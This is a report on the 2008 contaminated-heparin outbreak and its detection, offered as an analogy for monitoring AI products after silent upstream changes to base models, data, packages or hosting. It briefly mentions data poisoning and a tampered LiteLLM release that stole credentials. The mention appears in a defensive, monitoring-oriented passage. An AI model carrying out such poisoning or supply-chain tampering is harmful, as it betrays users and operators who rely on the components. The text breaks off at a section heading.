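# The 2008 contaminated-heparin episode as a case for monitoring AI systems after upstream changes

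## Background: heparin, safety monitoring and upstream changes in AI

Heparin is a blood-thinning drug made mostly from pig intestines. In 2007 and early 2008, American patients received heparin that contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a cheap substance similar enough to heparin to pass the release tests required before distribution. Dialysis staff noticed a run of severe allergic-type reactions, and investigators traced them to the drug and then to its ingredients. Companies that sell AI products also depend on components they did not make, such as training data or another firm's model, and these can change without anyone telling them. This report covers what the heparin discovery shows about monitoring AI systems after such a change. No published work seems to make this comparison explicitly, so the parallels are inferences from separate research on heparin and on AI.

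### From pig intestine to vial

Heparin stops clots from forming in veins, arteries and lungs. Patients receive it before dialysis and before operations such as coronary bypass, and manufacturers coat catheters and other devices with it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes it as medically necessary, meaning doctors have no adequate substitute. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reviewed the FDA's handling of the episode in *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), which describes heparin as a mixture of many similar chemical chains of different lengths. A similar substance could probably go unnoticed more easily in such a mixture than in a single pure compound.

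More than half of the world's finished heparin starts in China, which slaughters about five times as many pigs as the United States. David Strunce, then head of the ingredient maker Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), described the Chinese supply chain to Congress in his *Statement of David G. Strunce* (2008). Slaughterhouses send pig intestines to small workshops, which separate out the mucous lining and process it into crude heparin, a dry, unrefined material. Consolidators buy small quantities from several workshops and combine them. A company such as SPL then tests the combined material and purifies it into the active ingredient. A finished-drug company tests it again, sterilises it, packages it and ships it to hospitals and clinics.

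Baxter Healthcare, which supplied about half of US heparin, was at the end of one such chain. Representative Bart Stupak, who chaired the House subcommittee investigating the episode, described the chain in his *Statement of the Honorable Bart Stupak* (2008). Ten to twelve workshops, some of them selling through brokers, supplied two consolidators. The consolidators supplied SPL's plants in Changzhou and Wisconsin, which supplied Baxter's factory in New Jersey.

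Consolidators combine material from several workshops, so a single adulterated delivery can contaminate an otherwise genuine batch. A finished drug carries a lot number, which identifies its production batch so that the maker can trace and recall it. But the lot number on a vial can be traced only to the mixture, not to the workshop that supplied the adulterated material.

The downstream companies also had limited means of checking suppliers further up the chain. The Senate Finance Committee (2008) noted in a letter that Baxter audited the Changzhou plant, but that nothing ensured the quality of what consolidators, workshops and slaughterhouses delivered to it. Strunce told Congress that the plant had begun auditing and approving individual workshops in 2006, but if so, those audits did not keep OSCS out. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, a US policy research organisation, workshops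 and consolidators refused entry to Baxter's own investigators in 2008.

Baxter's supply chain had also changed openly. In 2004 the company moved its source of active ingredient from Wisconsin to Changzhou, which required applying to the FDA. Whoever put OSCS into crude heparin sought no approval. This was a silent change, because it altered how the product behaved and the people who relied on the product were not told.

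### Reporting harm after a drug is on sale

Post-market surveillance is the collection and study of safety information once a product is on sale. In the United States in 2008, it relied heavily on adverse-event reports, which record harm to patients using a product, whether or not the product caused it. The FDA kept reports about drugs and medical devices in separate databases.

Manufacturers had to pass on the reports they received. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and patients could report to the FDA or to the manufacturer, or could do nothing. The FDA had no power to compel doctors because, as the National Academies explain, the regulation of medical practice belongs to the states. Hospitals and nursing homes had a duty to report certain harms involving devices, but no such duty for drugs. This made for an odd result in dialysis, where a patient is attached to a machine and receives a drug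 at the same sitting. A hospital that blamed the machine for a serious reaction might have had to report it; a hospital that blamed the heparin could keep quiet. (Investigators did suspect a device at first.)

Compulsory reports could also be slow. In February 2008 the FDA asked Baxter to submit its heparin reports early, and officials told GAO that the reports would otherwise have been due later that year.

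An adverse event report does not prove that a drug caused the event. The FDA acknowledged this in January 2009 in its description of its drug database, *Adverse Event Reporting System*. The agency did not require proof of cause, reports often lacked the detail needed to judge it, and many events were never reported. Publicity about a problem or a drug's time on the market could also affect how many people reported. The FDA therefore could not use the database to calculate how common a reaction was.

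Reviewers can find a signal in such reports, meaning a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation. To recognise one, they need some idea of the background rate, which is how often the same harm occurs without the suspected cause. Signals were hard to recognise among heparin patients because people on dialysis or in heart surgery are already ill, take other drugs, and may collapse for reasons unrelated to heparin. If a pattern did stand out, the FDA might follow it with an epidemiological study, and then change the label, restrict the drug or, rarely, take it off the market. The FDA still treats reports as a source of hypotheses.

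The best-known figures from the episode count reported harms, whether or not contaminated heparin caused them. Stupak told his subcommittee that at least 81 deaths and 785 severe allergic reactions had been associated with heparin since January 2007. GAO later found that the FDA had been unable to link any of the reported deaths or reactions to contaminated heparin.

### The layers of an AI product

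Like heparin, an AI product is often put together by several organisations. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot whose model comes from one organisation and runs on another's machines. A developer adds safety filters and the client's information, and users then personalise the chatbot. Each party typically sees and controls only its own part.

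An upstream component is anything such a product takes from elsewhere. The table lists the usual layers. Most of the examples in its last column follow *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026).

| Layer | What it contributes | A change that can pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images and labels from which a model learns | A web-crawling service alters how it removes duplicates |
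| Base model | The general-purpose model that comes out of the first and largest round of training | The provider puts a new version behind the old name |
| Fine-tuning | Further training that fits the base model to a task | An add-on made for one base model ends up running on another |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation | The instructions assume an output format that a newer model no longer produces |
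| Retrieval sources | Documents that the product looks up while answering | Someone re-indexes the documents with a different tool, and searches return less relevant passages |
| Software packages | Code that connects and runs the other parts | A new release of one package alters the behaviour of code that relies on it |
| Hosting | The computers and serving software that run the model | The host stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory |

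The software layer alone is very large. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system from 48 widely used open-source projects and traced the projects' dependencies. They counted 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code.

Engineers can inspect some of these layers directly, for example by reading a system prompt or comparing two versions of a package line by line. A trained model, however, stores its behaviour in learned numbers, and reading them does not reveal what the model will do. An outsider also cannot check a model by repeating the training, because two runs of the same procedure produce different numbers. Neumann and Singh write that the parts of an AI supply chain are often more like a blended soup than a salad, so when something tastes off, nobody can pick out the ingredient responsible. The heparin consolidators created much the same difficulty when they combined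 their suppliers' deliveries.

One response is to keep an inventory of an AI system's components. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published recommendations on what such an inventory should contain. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) likens it to an ingredients list, covering models and datasets as well as ordinary software. An inventory would help a company find which of its products use a component already known to be bad. A similar list would have helped less against OSCS, because it records what suppliers declare, and the suppliers of the contaminated material declared it as heparin.

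Suppose the company behind the chatbot uses a hosted model, which a provider runs and customers reach over the internet through a software interface (an API). The company's engineers have written their prompts to suit the model's behavior, set their quality thresholds by its usual answers and adjusted their filters to the way it refuses requests. Then the provider updates the model behind the same interface. The company has changed nothing, but its chatbot starts declining refund questions that it used to answer. Cesarano and Monperrus, who discuss a similar case, point out that the company cannot undo the provider's update, as it could a change of its own. It would need the old snapshot of the model, which the provider in their example has stopped serving. A snapshot is a fixed, identifiable version of a model, and is the nearest thing in AI to a drug lot.

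A developer who relies on a conventional code library, by contrast, normally sees a new version number, tests the new version and decides whether to adopt it (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026, *Test Before You Deploy*). A mismatch between conventional components also tends to produce an error message. But a chatbot with an altered model still produces fluent answers at the usual speed, much as the contaminated heparin still thinned blood.

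### Three kinds of upstream change

The intent behind an upstream change affects who could have warned of it. People who deliberately adulterate a product conceal the change. The FDA's working definition of adulteration for economic gain covers the fraudulent and intentional addition or substitution of a substance to make a product look more valuable or cost less to produce.

The heparin contamination was almost certainly deliberate. The contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), does not occur in nature. Someone has to make it by chemically adding sulfate groups to chondroitin sulfate, an inexpensive dietary supplement, which then acts as a blood thinner. The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008) cites an FDA official's estimate that OSCS cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin. OSCS made up between 2 and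 50 per cent of the active ingredient in samples from Changzhou, and the upper end of that range is hard to explain as an accidental impurity.

The Pew Charitable Trusts add a market motive. A virus had thinned China's pig herds, and the cost of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007. Later tests of stored samples showed that OSCS was in the supply as early as May 2006, so the price rise cannot explain how the practice began, though it may explain why it grew.

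The case for intent is still circumstantial. Chinese officials denied that the contamination happened in China, and RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported seven years after the deaths that nobody had found the people responsible. One research group proposed that the OSCS came from a by-product of heparin manufacture rather than from animal cartilage, but another group's analysis found evidence against this. The by-product would also have needed the extra sulfate, so the dispute is mostly about which raw material the forger used.

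AI systems can also be adulterated. In data poisoning, attackers deliberately place harmful material in a model's training data. Attackers also target the software used with models. Early in 2026, they published a tampered release of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to language models, and used it to steal passwords and cloud credentials.

A supplier can change a product without committing fraud. It may intend to make the product better, safer or cheaper to run, but some customers may find it worse, and they may not be told about the change. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered the default "effort" that its Claude model puts into answering. The executive in charge of its coding product said that users had complained about how much text the model used per task. Other users then complained that the results had got worse, and some accused the company of not being candid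 about its changes.

An accidental fault changes a product's behaviour without anyone intending it. Chishti and colleagues cite three bugs that degraded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16 per cent of requests while the interface stayed the same. Other faults are easier to notice. On 4 June 2026 a newly released software dependency caused about 82 per cent of code-review requests to GitHub's Copilot assistant to fail for almost an hour and a half, according to GitHub (2026). In January a configuration error during a model update had taken down Copilot's chat features. GitHub reversed the change within the hour, but full recovery took another 35 minutes because OpenAI, an upstream provider, was also having problems (GitHub, 2026).

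Most upstream changes in AI are probably honest updates or accidental faults. This is a judgement based on how routinely providers retrain and reconfigure their models, not on a count of changes. It affects how far the heparin case applies to AI, because whoever made OSCS had every reason to choose something that the standard tests would miss and no reason to admit it. A provider that updates a model knows it has done so and could tell its customers the same day. An accidental fault may come with no notice, because the supplier may learn of it only when users complain.

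## Hospital reports and the case-control study

The first warning about heparin also came from people using the product. On 4 January 2008, two children at St. Louis Children's Hospital had sudden, life-threatening reactions during dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. Their eyes, lips and tongues swelled, their hearts raced and their blood pressure fell dangerously low. Medication relieved the symptoms. Hospital staff told the FDA the same day, and Baxter began recalling heparin less than two weeks later.

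### The cluster in St. Louis

Two patients in the same unit had reacted similarly in November 2007, just after staff connected them to the dialysis machines. Staff blamed ethylene oxide, according to *Quick thinking by WUSM physician leads to international investigation*, an account from Washington University, whose doctors work at the hospital. Ethylene oxide is used to sterilise dialysis equipment and is a common cause of allergic reactions in dialysis patients. The unit changed its sterilising chemicals to remove any trace of it.

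This was a reasonable mistake, because equipment had caused such clusters before. *Acute Allergic Reactions Associated with Reprocessed Hemodialyzers* (Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 1989) describes nine patients at a Virginia centre who had 12 reactions, all within ten minutes of starting treatment. The reactions involved dialysers (the filters that clean the blood) that the centre had cleaned and reused. In St. Louis, the timing also seemed to point to the equipment. Alexis Elward, the infectious-disease specialist whom the unit called in January, suspected a chemical because the reactions seemed to start as soon as blood touched the tubing. But dialysis patients usually receive heparin too, so the timing could not show whether the drug or the equipment was responsible.

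About 15 people worked late into that Friday night. They recorded the lot numbers of drugs and chemicals, put equipment aside, took cultures from the water supply and reviewed the unit's procedures. Elward searched the medical literature and found heparin listed as the second most common cause of allergic reactions in dialysis patients, after ethylene oxide. WashU's *Drama in the Dialysis Unit* explains that the heparin reactions in earlier papers had different symptoms from the children's. That evening, before it had settled on a cause, the team posted warnings on email lists for children's doctors and dialysis staff, reported the reactions to the FDA, and contacted CDC and the state health department. CDC dates its first notification to Monday 7 January, when the state health department passed on the hospital's report.

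The FDA also began with the equipment and contacted a device manufacturer, but by Monday its staff were at the hospital collecting heparin samples, and Elward had told Baxter about the reactions. The unit then replaced all its equipment, water sources and drugs, switched to another company's heparin and moved to a different part of the hospital. Changing everything at once was the safe choice because the children could not go long without dialysis, but it meant that if the reactions stopped, nobody could tell which change had stopped them.

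The hospital could not have identified the cause from its own patients. CDC eventually counted eight episodes there, in four children. Elward said later that the team knew it was "statistically underpowered", meaning it had too few patients to distinguish a cause from a coincidence. Patients in one unit also tend to receive the same drugs and use the same filters and water, so comparing them does little to show which of these is responsible.

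### From one hospital to a national pattern

CDC asked kidney specialists and health departments across the country for similar cases, and answers came quickly. CDC's *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis* (2008) reports that on 9 January a dialysis supply company told the agency it had received about 50 similar reports in the previous two weeks, from clinics in six states. A second company had heard of such reactions as early as 10 December. Suppliers had therefore been receiving reports for almost a month before any federal agency knew of the problem. Also on 9 January, CDC told the FDA that the reactions might be connected with Baxter's heparin.

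To count cases consistently, CDC classed a case as confirmed if the patient had a severe allergic-type reaction with hives or swelling, particularly of the mouth, eyelids or throat. A case was probable if the patient had at least two signs from a longer list, which included low blood pressure with a fast heartbeat, shortness of breath, and nausea or vomiting. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the final study, only 24 per cent of the dialysis reactions involved facial swelling, and hives were rare or absent. About half involved low blood pressure or nausea, which are common enough in dialysis patients not to attract attention. The broader category was therefore important, because a search limited to reactions like those of the two children in January would probably have missed most of the outbreak.

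By 30 January CDC had found 65 confirmed or probable cases at 19 dialysis facilities in 12 states. The facilities used dialysers from four companies, and the most common make was used in only 40 per cent of the cases, while Baxter's heparin was used in 94 per cent. CDC concluded that the usual causes, including filter membranes, ethylene oxide and the reuse of dialysers, were unlikely to explain the outbreak.

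On 17 January, Baxter responded to the reports it was receiving by recalling nine lots. All nine came from one plant, and eight were made between September and November 2007. On 21 January, another dialysis patient reacted after receiving heparin from a recalled lot, and CDC found signs of delay in removing the lots from distribution.

### Comparing clinics with and without reactions

The 94 per cent figure suggested a link to Baxter's heparin, but the strength of that evidence depended on how many unaffected clinics also used it. If nearly every clinic in the country had used Baxter's heparin, nearly every patient with a reaction would have received it, whatever the cause.

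A case-control study supplies the missing comparison. Investigators start with people or places where the harm has occurred (the cases) and find others where it has not (the controls). They then look back at how often each group was exposed to the suspected cause. The method is quick and suits rare harms because investigators don't have to follow thousands of patients and wait for a few to fall ill.

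*Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (Blossom et al., published in December 2008) reports the CDC's case-control study. Investigators identified 152 reactions in 113 patients from 13 states, including 130 reactions in 100 dialysis patients and eight in six patients undergoing heart procedures. They then compared 21 dialysis facilities that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All 21 affected facilities used Baxter's heparin, compared with one of the 23 controls (4.3 per cent).

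| | Used Baxter heparin | Did not use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities with reactions | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Facilities without reactions | 1 | 22 | 23 |

Chance does not plausibly explain this split. If Baxter's heparin had nothing to do with the reactions, and the 22 facilities using it were randomly distributed among the 44, the probability that all 21 affected facilities used it would be about one in 90 billion.

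It is a little puzzling that only one of the 23 control facilities used Baxter's heparin, since Baxter's market share would suggest about half. Perhaps dialysis clinics' purchasing differed from the national pattern, or the controls differed from the affected clinics in some other way. The conclusion does not depend on the explanation. If 12 of the controls had used Baxter's heparin, the same calculation would give odds of roughly one in 5,700, still far too small to attribute the pattern to chance.

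The investigators then examined lot information, which they had for 130 of the reactions. In 128 of these, the facility had heparin containing OSCS on the premises, which shows only that the patient could have received it. More direct evidence comes from the 54 reactions for which the investigators knew which lot the patient was given. In 52 of those, the lot was contaminated. They did not know the lot for most reactions because, as WashU notes, hospitals and clinics do not routinely record the lot number when they give heparin, even though every vial carried one.

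### What the comparison could establish

The study gives very strong evidence that something about Baxter's heparin was connected with the reactions, but weaker evidence of what it was. Any feature peculiar to Baxter's vials, such as a preservative or a packaging fault, would have produced the same split between facilities. The lot data narrow the possibilities, but the investigators had only one clinic that used Baxter's product without any reactions, and they would have needed many to separate contaminated from clean Baxter heparin.

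Laboratory work filled much of this gap by showing that OSCS could set off the kind of reaction that patients had. Ram Sasisekharan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the study's senior author, told MIT News that this evidence was also not enough by itself, and that it took the epidemiological study to connect OSCS with what had happened to patients.

Publicity could also have distorted the comparison, because clinics that used Baxter's heparin had more reason to notice and report bad reactions once the company had announced a recall. This probably added some cases, but it cannot explain the outbreak, since the supply company's 50 or so reports came before anyone had publicly named Baxter.

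What happened after the first recall fits the same explanation. Reports to CDC dropped considerably, and the last reaction reported to the agency was on 31 January. The fit is not perfect, because Baxter (2008) announced on 11 February that it had since received reports of reactions to other lots, though those lots may well have contained OSCS too.

A case-control study also cannot show how likely a patient who receives the drug is to have a reaction, because the investigators choose how many cases and controls to include. Other evidence suggests that the risk was low. Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues think it likely that millions of American patients received contaminated heparin in 2007 and 2008 (*Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, 2014). Even if CDC heard of only a small fraction of the reactions, the great majority of those patients cannot have had a severe one.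 If the risk was that low, many hospitals using contaminated lots would have seen one case or none, and had no cluster to report.

### Why the method worked

The cause was unusually easy to find, partly because another company, APP Pharmaceuticals, sold about as much heparin as Baxter. Many dialysis clinics therefore gave the same treatment to the same kind of patient with APP's drug. If Baxter had supplied every clinic, the facilities with reactions and those without would all have used its heparin, and comparing them would not have linked the reactions to it.

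Second, the reactions were fast. Dialysis patients reacted on average five minutes after receiving heparin, and typically within 30 minutes. They were still attached to the machine, with a nurse nearby, and there were only a few possible causes. If the contaminant had caused, say, a decline in heart function over several months, patients would have been at home when it appeared, and their doctors would have had many likelier explanations.

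Even some of the fast reactions seem to have escaped notice. *Finding Potential Adverse Events in the Unstructured Text* (2021) describes a computer search of hospital staff's notes on their patients. The search found increases in sudden low blood pressure after heparin. The doctors and nurses had not connected the two in these cases, so they had probably not reported them. Low blood pressure on its own can be a mild form of the same allergic-type reaction. The increases subsided when companies recalled contaminated heparin, which supports a link to the contamination. But they had begun before 2006, earlier than the researchers expected and before the first stored sample known to contain OSCS, so contamination may not explain all of them.

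### Deaths and "first use"

Both "fatal" and "first-use" would be inaccurate descriptions of the reactions in this episode. The CDC study provides the strongest evidence linking the reactions to Baxter's heparin, and none of its 113 patients died. The deaths reported in accounts of the episode come mainly from the national adverse-event reports, which do not establish cause. The reactions were still dangerous, and some patients might have died without prompt treatment.

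In CDC's work on dialysers, "first-use syndrome" means a reaction to a new dialysis filter, not a reaction to a patient's first dose of a drug. Doctors have attributed it to the filter's membrane or to ethylene oxide left over from sterilisation. Using the term for the heparin outbreak suggests that patients were reacting to the filters, an explanation that the St. Louis staff tried in November and that CDC later judged unlikely.

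Some patients reacted to the contaminated drug more than once. There were 39 more reactions than patients, and four children in St. Louis had eight episodes among them. Patients on long-term dialysis receive heparin at most of their sessions, often several times a week, so a clinic that treated the first reaction as an isolated event could give the same patient the same heparin a few days later.

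### Why the wide recall waited

By early February, Baxter was receiving reports of problems with lots other than the nine already recalled, and with other vial sizes. It suspended production of its multi-dose vials and told the FDA that it wanted to recall almost all of its heparin. GAO found that on 8 February the FDA worked with the company to postpone the recall.

The reason was the risk of a shortage. A full recall would have removed about half of the national supply of a drug with no adequate substitute. It would also have removed clean heparin, because the FDA could not tell it from contaminated heparin until late February. Baxter argued on 11 February that withdrawing its heparin would create more risk for patients who needed the drug than leaving it on sale, although it gave no figures for either risk. The FDA agreed, warning in an advisory that day that a sudden shortage would have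 serious consequences for public health.

Baxter therefore kept distributing heparin that both it and the FDA considered suspect. The FDA advised doctors who had no alternative to use the lowest dose they could, give it slowly and watch the patient closely. Large doses given all at once seemed the most dangerous.

How long this lasted depended on APP, which at first could not produce enough for the whole country. On 21 February, Drug Store News (2008) reported that the company was ready to meet the demand for multi-dose vials after the FDA approved additional production lines. Baxter announced the wide recall of all its single-dose and multi-dose vials a week later, on 28 February, though GAO dates the recall itself to the 29th. Only Baxter's large bags of dilute heparin solution stayed on the market. The FDA explained that their heparin came from a different manufacturer and that nobody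 had reported a reaction to them.

The decision looks defensible given what officials knew, but it relied on APP's heparin being clean. APP also bought most of its crude heparin from China, and GAO found that its main supplier was among the Chinese manufacturers that regulators had linked to contaminated heparin in other countries. The FDA investigated and concluded that the heparin APP sold in the United States was not contaminated, and it told reporters on 5 March that tests had found no contaminant (FDA, 2008). If APP's heparin had also been contaminated, the country would have had no safe replacement for Baxter's. CDC might also have had no unaffected clinics to compare, and investigators could have gone back to suspecting the dialysis machines.

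## The adverse-event database

The FDA's adverse-event database covered the whole country, so it should have been a better place than any single hospital to notice a problem with heparin. The outbreak is clear in hindsight from the FDA's monthly report counts for January 2007 to June 2009, which GAO published. The counts begin to climb well before the St. Louis hospital contacted the agency in January 2008, but the FDA did not have them at the time.

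### The monthly counts

| Month of the event | Reports of deaths | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to September 2007 (monthly average) | 10.5 | 10.25 | 20.75 |
| October 2007 | 15 | 29 | 44 |
| November 2007 | 23 | 45 | 68 |
| December 2007 | 42 | 140 | 182 |
| January 2008 | 50 | 353 | 403 |
| February 2008 | 54 | 122 | 176 |
| March 2008 | 28 | 84 | 112 |
| April 2008 | 11 | 48 | 59 |
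| May 2008 | 3 | 20 | 23 |

A simple statistical alarm would have flagged the rise in October 2007. The background rate, averaged over February to September 2007, was 20.75 reports a month. (January is excluded because the database assigns an event to 1 January when the reporter gives only the year, and 59 of that month's 77 reports were dated this way.) If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the standard deviation, which measures how much the monthly count varies by chance, is about the square root of the average, or 4.56. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at 20.75 + 3 × 4.56, or about 34 reports, and October had 44.

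This rule is an illustration, not one the FDA used, and the result depends somewhat on the details. The eight monthly counts had a standard deviation of 6.8, which is larger than the square-root estimate. Using it raises the threshold to 41, which October still passes. The counts also rose over those months, from 13 to around 30. Allowing for this trend gives an expected 33 reports in October and a threshold of about 50, so the alarm would not have sounded until November, when there were 68. Someone with complete counts could therefore have raised the question at the beginning of November or December 2007, five to nine weeks before the hospital's call.

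### What the FDA could see at the time

GAO counted each report in the month the event happened, but many reports reached the FDA much later, so nobody had complete counts in 2007.

The delay is clearest for deaths. *Information on Adverse Event Reports and Heparin*, an FDA web page updated in June 2008, lists 246 deaths of heparin patients since January 2007, of which 97 followed events in 2007. Only eight of the 246 reports had reached the FDA before 1 January 2008. An April version of the page, reproduced on a lawyer's blog as *Heparin Update* (2008), implies 12 early reports, so the FDA presumably merged or redated a few. Someone who searched the database on 31 December 2007 would have found at most about a dozen heparin deaths for that year, far fewer than the 55 that the FDA eventually counted for 2006.

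Reports of other reactions also seem to have arrived slowly. According to FDA's *Public Health Advisory* (2008), the agency and Baxter had received nearly 350 reports between late December and the second week of February. GAO's table lists 585 reports of events in December and January alone, although that figure includes duplicates.

Duplicates arise when, for example, a hospital and a manufacturer report the same event. For February to September 2007, GAO's table lists 84 deaths and the FDA's page lists 35. Duplicates probably explain part of the difference, and reports that arrived after the FDA compiled its page may explain the rest. Default dates also inflate the peak in January 2008, since 106 of that month's 403 reports were assigned to it only because nobody had supplied a month. Without them, January still has the highest count, at 297.

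The FDA also needed a reason to look at heparin in particular. It received about 400,000 reports a year on all drugs, over 90 per cent of them from manufacturers. To study the heparin reports, staff at the FDA's drug centre had to retrieve them, enter the details into spreadsheets by hand and remove the duplicates. Officials told GAO that this took a great deal of time. The staff did this work during the crisis, when they already suspected heparin.

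Late reports also made it hard to tell when the outbreak ended. At a press briefing on 21 April (FDA, 2008), Janet Woodcock, the centre's director, said that reported deaths had returned to their usual level in March. By June the agency's page showed 14 deaths for March, about three times the monthly average for 2006. Counts for the most recent months in such a table tend to be too low, so the table can suggest that a problem is over before it is.

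Publicity probably inflated the rise in adverse-event reports. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections*, used software to remove duplicates and counted the reports that mentioned both heparin and dialysis. They found 163 a month from November 2007 to March 2008, compared with 12.5 a month in the rest of 2000 to 2010. They warn that news of the recall may also have prompted reports of unrelated events.

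The kinds of event reported changed as well as the number. Low blood pressure appeared in 47 per cent of the reports from the outbreak and 21 per cent of the others, and stomach and bowel symptoms appeared in 52 per cent and 19 per cent. The share mentioning a drop in platelets, a well-known side effect of ordinary heparin, hardly changed. General publicity about heparin should have increased all of these reports by about the same proportion, though news stories that named the symptoms could have increased reports of the first two more.

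### Three probable deaths and the figure of 81

The reports were even less useful for deciding what had killed particular patients. The FDA reviewed 94 death reports it had received between January and March 2008. It rated heparin a "probable or likely" cause if the reaction began within an hour of the dose, the patient died during the reaction or within hours of receiving the drug, and neither illness nor another drug was a likely explanation. It rated heparin a "possible" cause if the timing fitted but something else might have contributed, and an "unlikely" one if the delay was longer or another explanation was more plausible.

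Of the 94 reports, 68 mentioned allergic-type symptoms. Based on GAO's account, the table compares the FDA's ratings of these 68 reports with what the agency knew about the heparin.

| Was heparin the cause? | Heparin contaminated | Heparin not contaminated | Status unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable or likely | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Possible | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Unlikely | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Unable to assess | 2 | 3 | 30 |

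The FDA rated the other 26 deaths either unlikely or impossible to assess.

The three "probable or likely" ratings are judgements about heparin in general. Uncontaminated heparin can also cause allergic reactions, though rarely, so attributing a death to OSCS required knowing which lot the patient had received. GAO found a lot number in only 13 of the 94 reports. Of the 46 submitted voluntarily, 28 did not name the manufacturer. FDA staff went back to some of the reporters, but could determine whether the heparin was contaminated in only 12 cases. Five of those patients had received contaminated heparin and seven had not. A company that collects complaints about an AI product without recording which model snapshot was running would have a similar difficulty.

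Even with a lot number, investigators could not always have determined whether contaminated heparin caused an adverse event, because many of these patients were already very ill. GAO found that 63 of the reports listed several conditions.

The widely quoted figure of 81 deaths comes from the same database and was an interim count. Medical News Today (2008) reported that the FDA had raised its count from 19 in March to 62 on 8 April. The count reached 81 by 21 April and 149 in June. The figure of 81 is probably still quoted because it was current when Congress took up the matter that spring.

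The count of 81 covers patients who died after receiving any company's heparin since January 2007 and whose reports mentioned low blood pressure or at least one allergic symptom. When a reporter at the FDA briefing described the deaths as linked to the reactions, Woodcock replied, "We aren't saying they're linked." She could not say how many of the patients had received Baxter's product.

Baxter's own count was much lower. According to Medical News Today, the company had received 38 reports of deaths and attributed only four to unexplained allergic reactions. It said that in the other 34, either the patient had another condition that explained the death or the report contained too little information. Baxter had an interest in a low number, but GAO also found that reports lacked basic details.

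Some later accounts treat 81 as the established death toll. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* (Vilanova, Vairo and colleagues, 2019), for instance, states that the adulterated heparin "provoked 81 deaths". The true number could be lower, since low blood pressure is common in dying patients whatever the cause. It could also be higher, because doctors may not have reported every death. There were certainly more reports than usual, as the FDA had found only three deaths with such symptoms in all of 2006. But the reports do not give a reliable estimate of how many people OSCS killed.

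### Contamination without an alarm

OSCS had been in the global supply of crude heparin since at least May 2006, 20 months before the hospital called. Because it takes time to turn the raw material into a finished drug, the FDA thought contaminated products had generally reached patients in 2007.

It is hard to tell whether patients were already reacting early that year. On the FDA's page, 22 of the 41 deaths for January to September 2007 involved allergic symptoms or low blood pressure, compared with three of 55 in 2006. This could be a sign of early harm from OSCS, but the overall death count was steady at about 4.6 a month in both periods. Almost all the reports for 2007 also arrived in 2008, by which time many reporters would have known which symptoms to mention, and that alone might explain the difference.

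The background rate of 20.75 in the alarm calculation above comes from months when contaminated heparin was probably already in use, so it may include some of the reactions the alarm is meant to detect. The same could happen with an AI system if engineers measured its normal behaviour after a gradual upstream change had begun.

By late April 2008 the FDA knew of eleven countries with OSCS in their heparin, but regulators had noticed a rise in adverse reactions in only two of them, the United States and Germany. Chinese officials took this as evidence that OSCS had not caused the reactions, and suggested that something specific to Baxter's heparin had caused the American ones.

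This objection was reasonable, and Woodcock acknowledged that the FDA could not rule out other causes. But she pointed out that Germany had seen a similar cluster among dialysis patients, and that contaminated products elsewhere came from various companies. Chinese officials also said that patients had reacted to a lot that did not contain the contaminant, but American laboratories found OSCS in the same lot. The Chinese laboratory had tested a different sample, and another FDA official said that one of the Chinese methods was less sensitive.

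Researchers and officials offered several explanations for the difference between countries. American doctors often give a large dose of heparin into a vein all at once, and every reaction known to the FDA in April had followed such a dose. Doctors in Europe more often use low-molecular-weight heparin, which patients usually receive under the skin. Reporting systems also differ, so some countries may have had reactions their regulators never heard about. The dosing explanation has the most direct support, but it is hard to separate from the others because nobody compared otherwise similar patients across countries.

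Reactions were uncommon even among Americans who received contaminated heparin, and Zhou and colleagues looked for a reason in patients' blood. OSCS activates the enzyme kallikrein, which lowers blood pressure, and the protein C1 inhibitor restrains this process. OSCS produced far more kallikrein activity in human plasma after the researchers removed C1 inhibitor, and the activity stopped when they added enough of it back.

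They then tested plasma from 40 healthy people and 32 patients with septic shock. Samples with more working C1 inhibitor tended to show less kallikrein activity, but the correlation was only −0.41, so differences in the inhibitor account for about a sixth of the variation. These differences may be one reason some patients reacted and others did not, but there must be other reasons.

Vilanova and colleagues found that OSCS made up about 5 per cent of some of the heparin used at their hospital in Rio de Janeiro, but none of the patients who received it had an allergic reaction or a sudden fall in blood pressure. The researchers suggest that the amount was too small, and also that the OSCS may have lost some of its sulfate in transport or storage, because it failed to activate the enzyme pathway in laboratory tests. The second explanation seems stronger, since Zhou and colleagues found roughly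 the same kallikrein activity in plasma across a thirtyfold range of OSCS concentrations. It took a chemical analysis to find the contamination, because staff watching for reactions would have had no reason to suspect this heparin.

Brazil had another heparin problem at around the same time. The country's leading brand, made from pig intestines, left the market in 2008. Other companies' products replaced it, some made from pigs and some from cattle, but all labelled as the same drug. Cattle heparin is about half as potent by weight, so a vial of the same stated strength contains about twice as much of it. Surgeons therefore need more protamine, the drug that neutralises heparin after an operation. Hospitals began to report bleeding during and after heart surgery, and doctors first blamed the adulterated heparin, although its known effect was low blood pressure. Vilanova and colleagues conclude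 that the real cause was protamine doses designed for pig heparin.

### Heart-surgery patients in St. Louis

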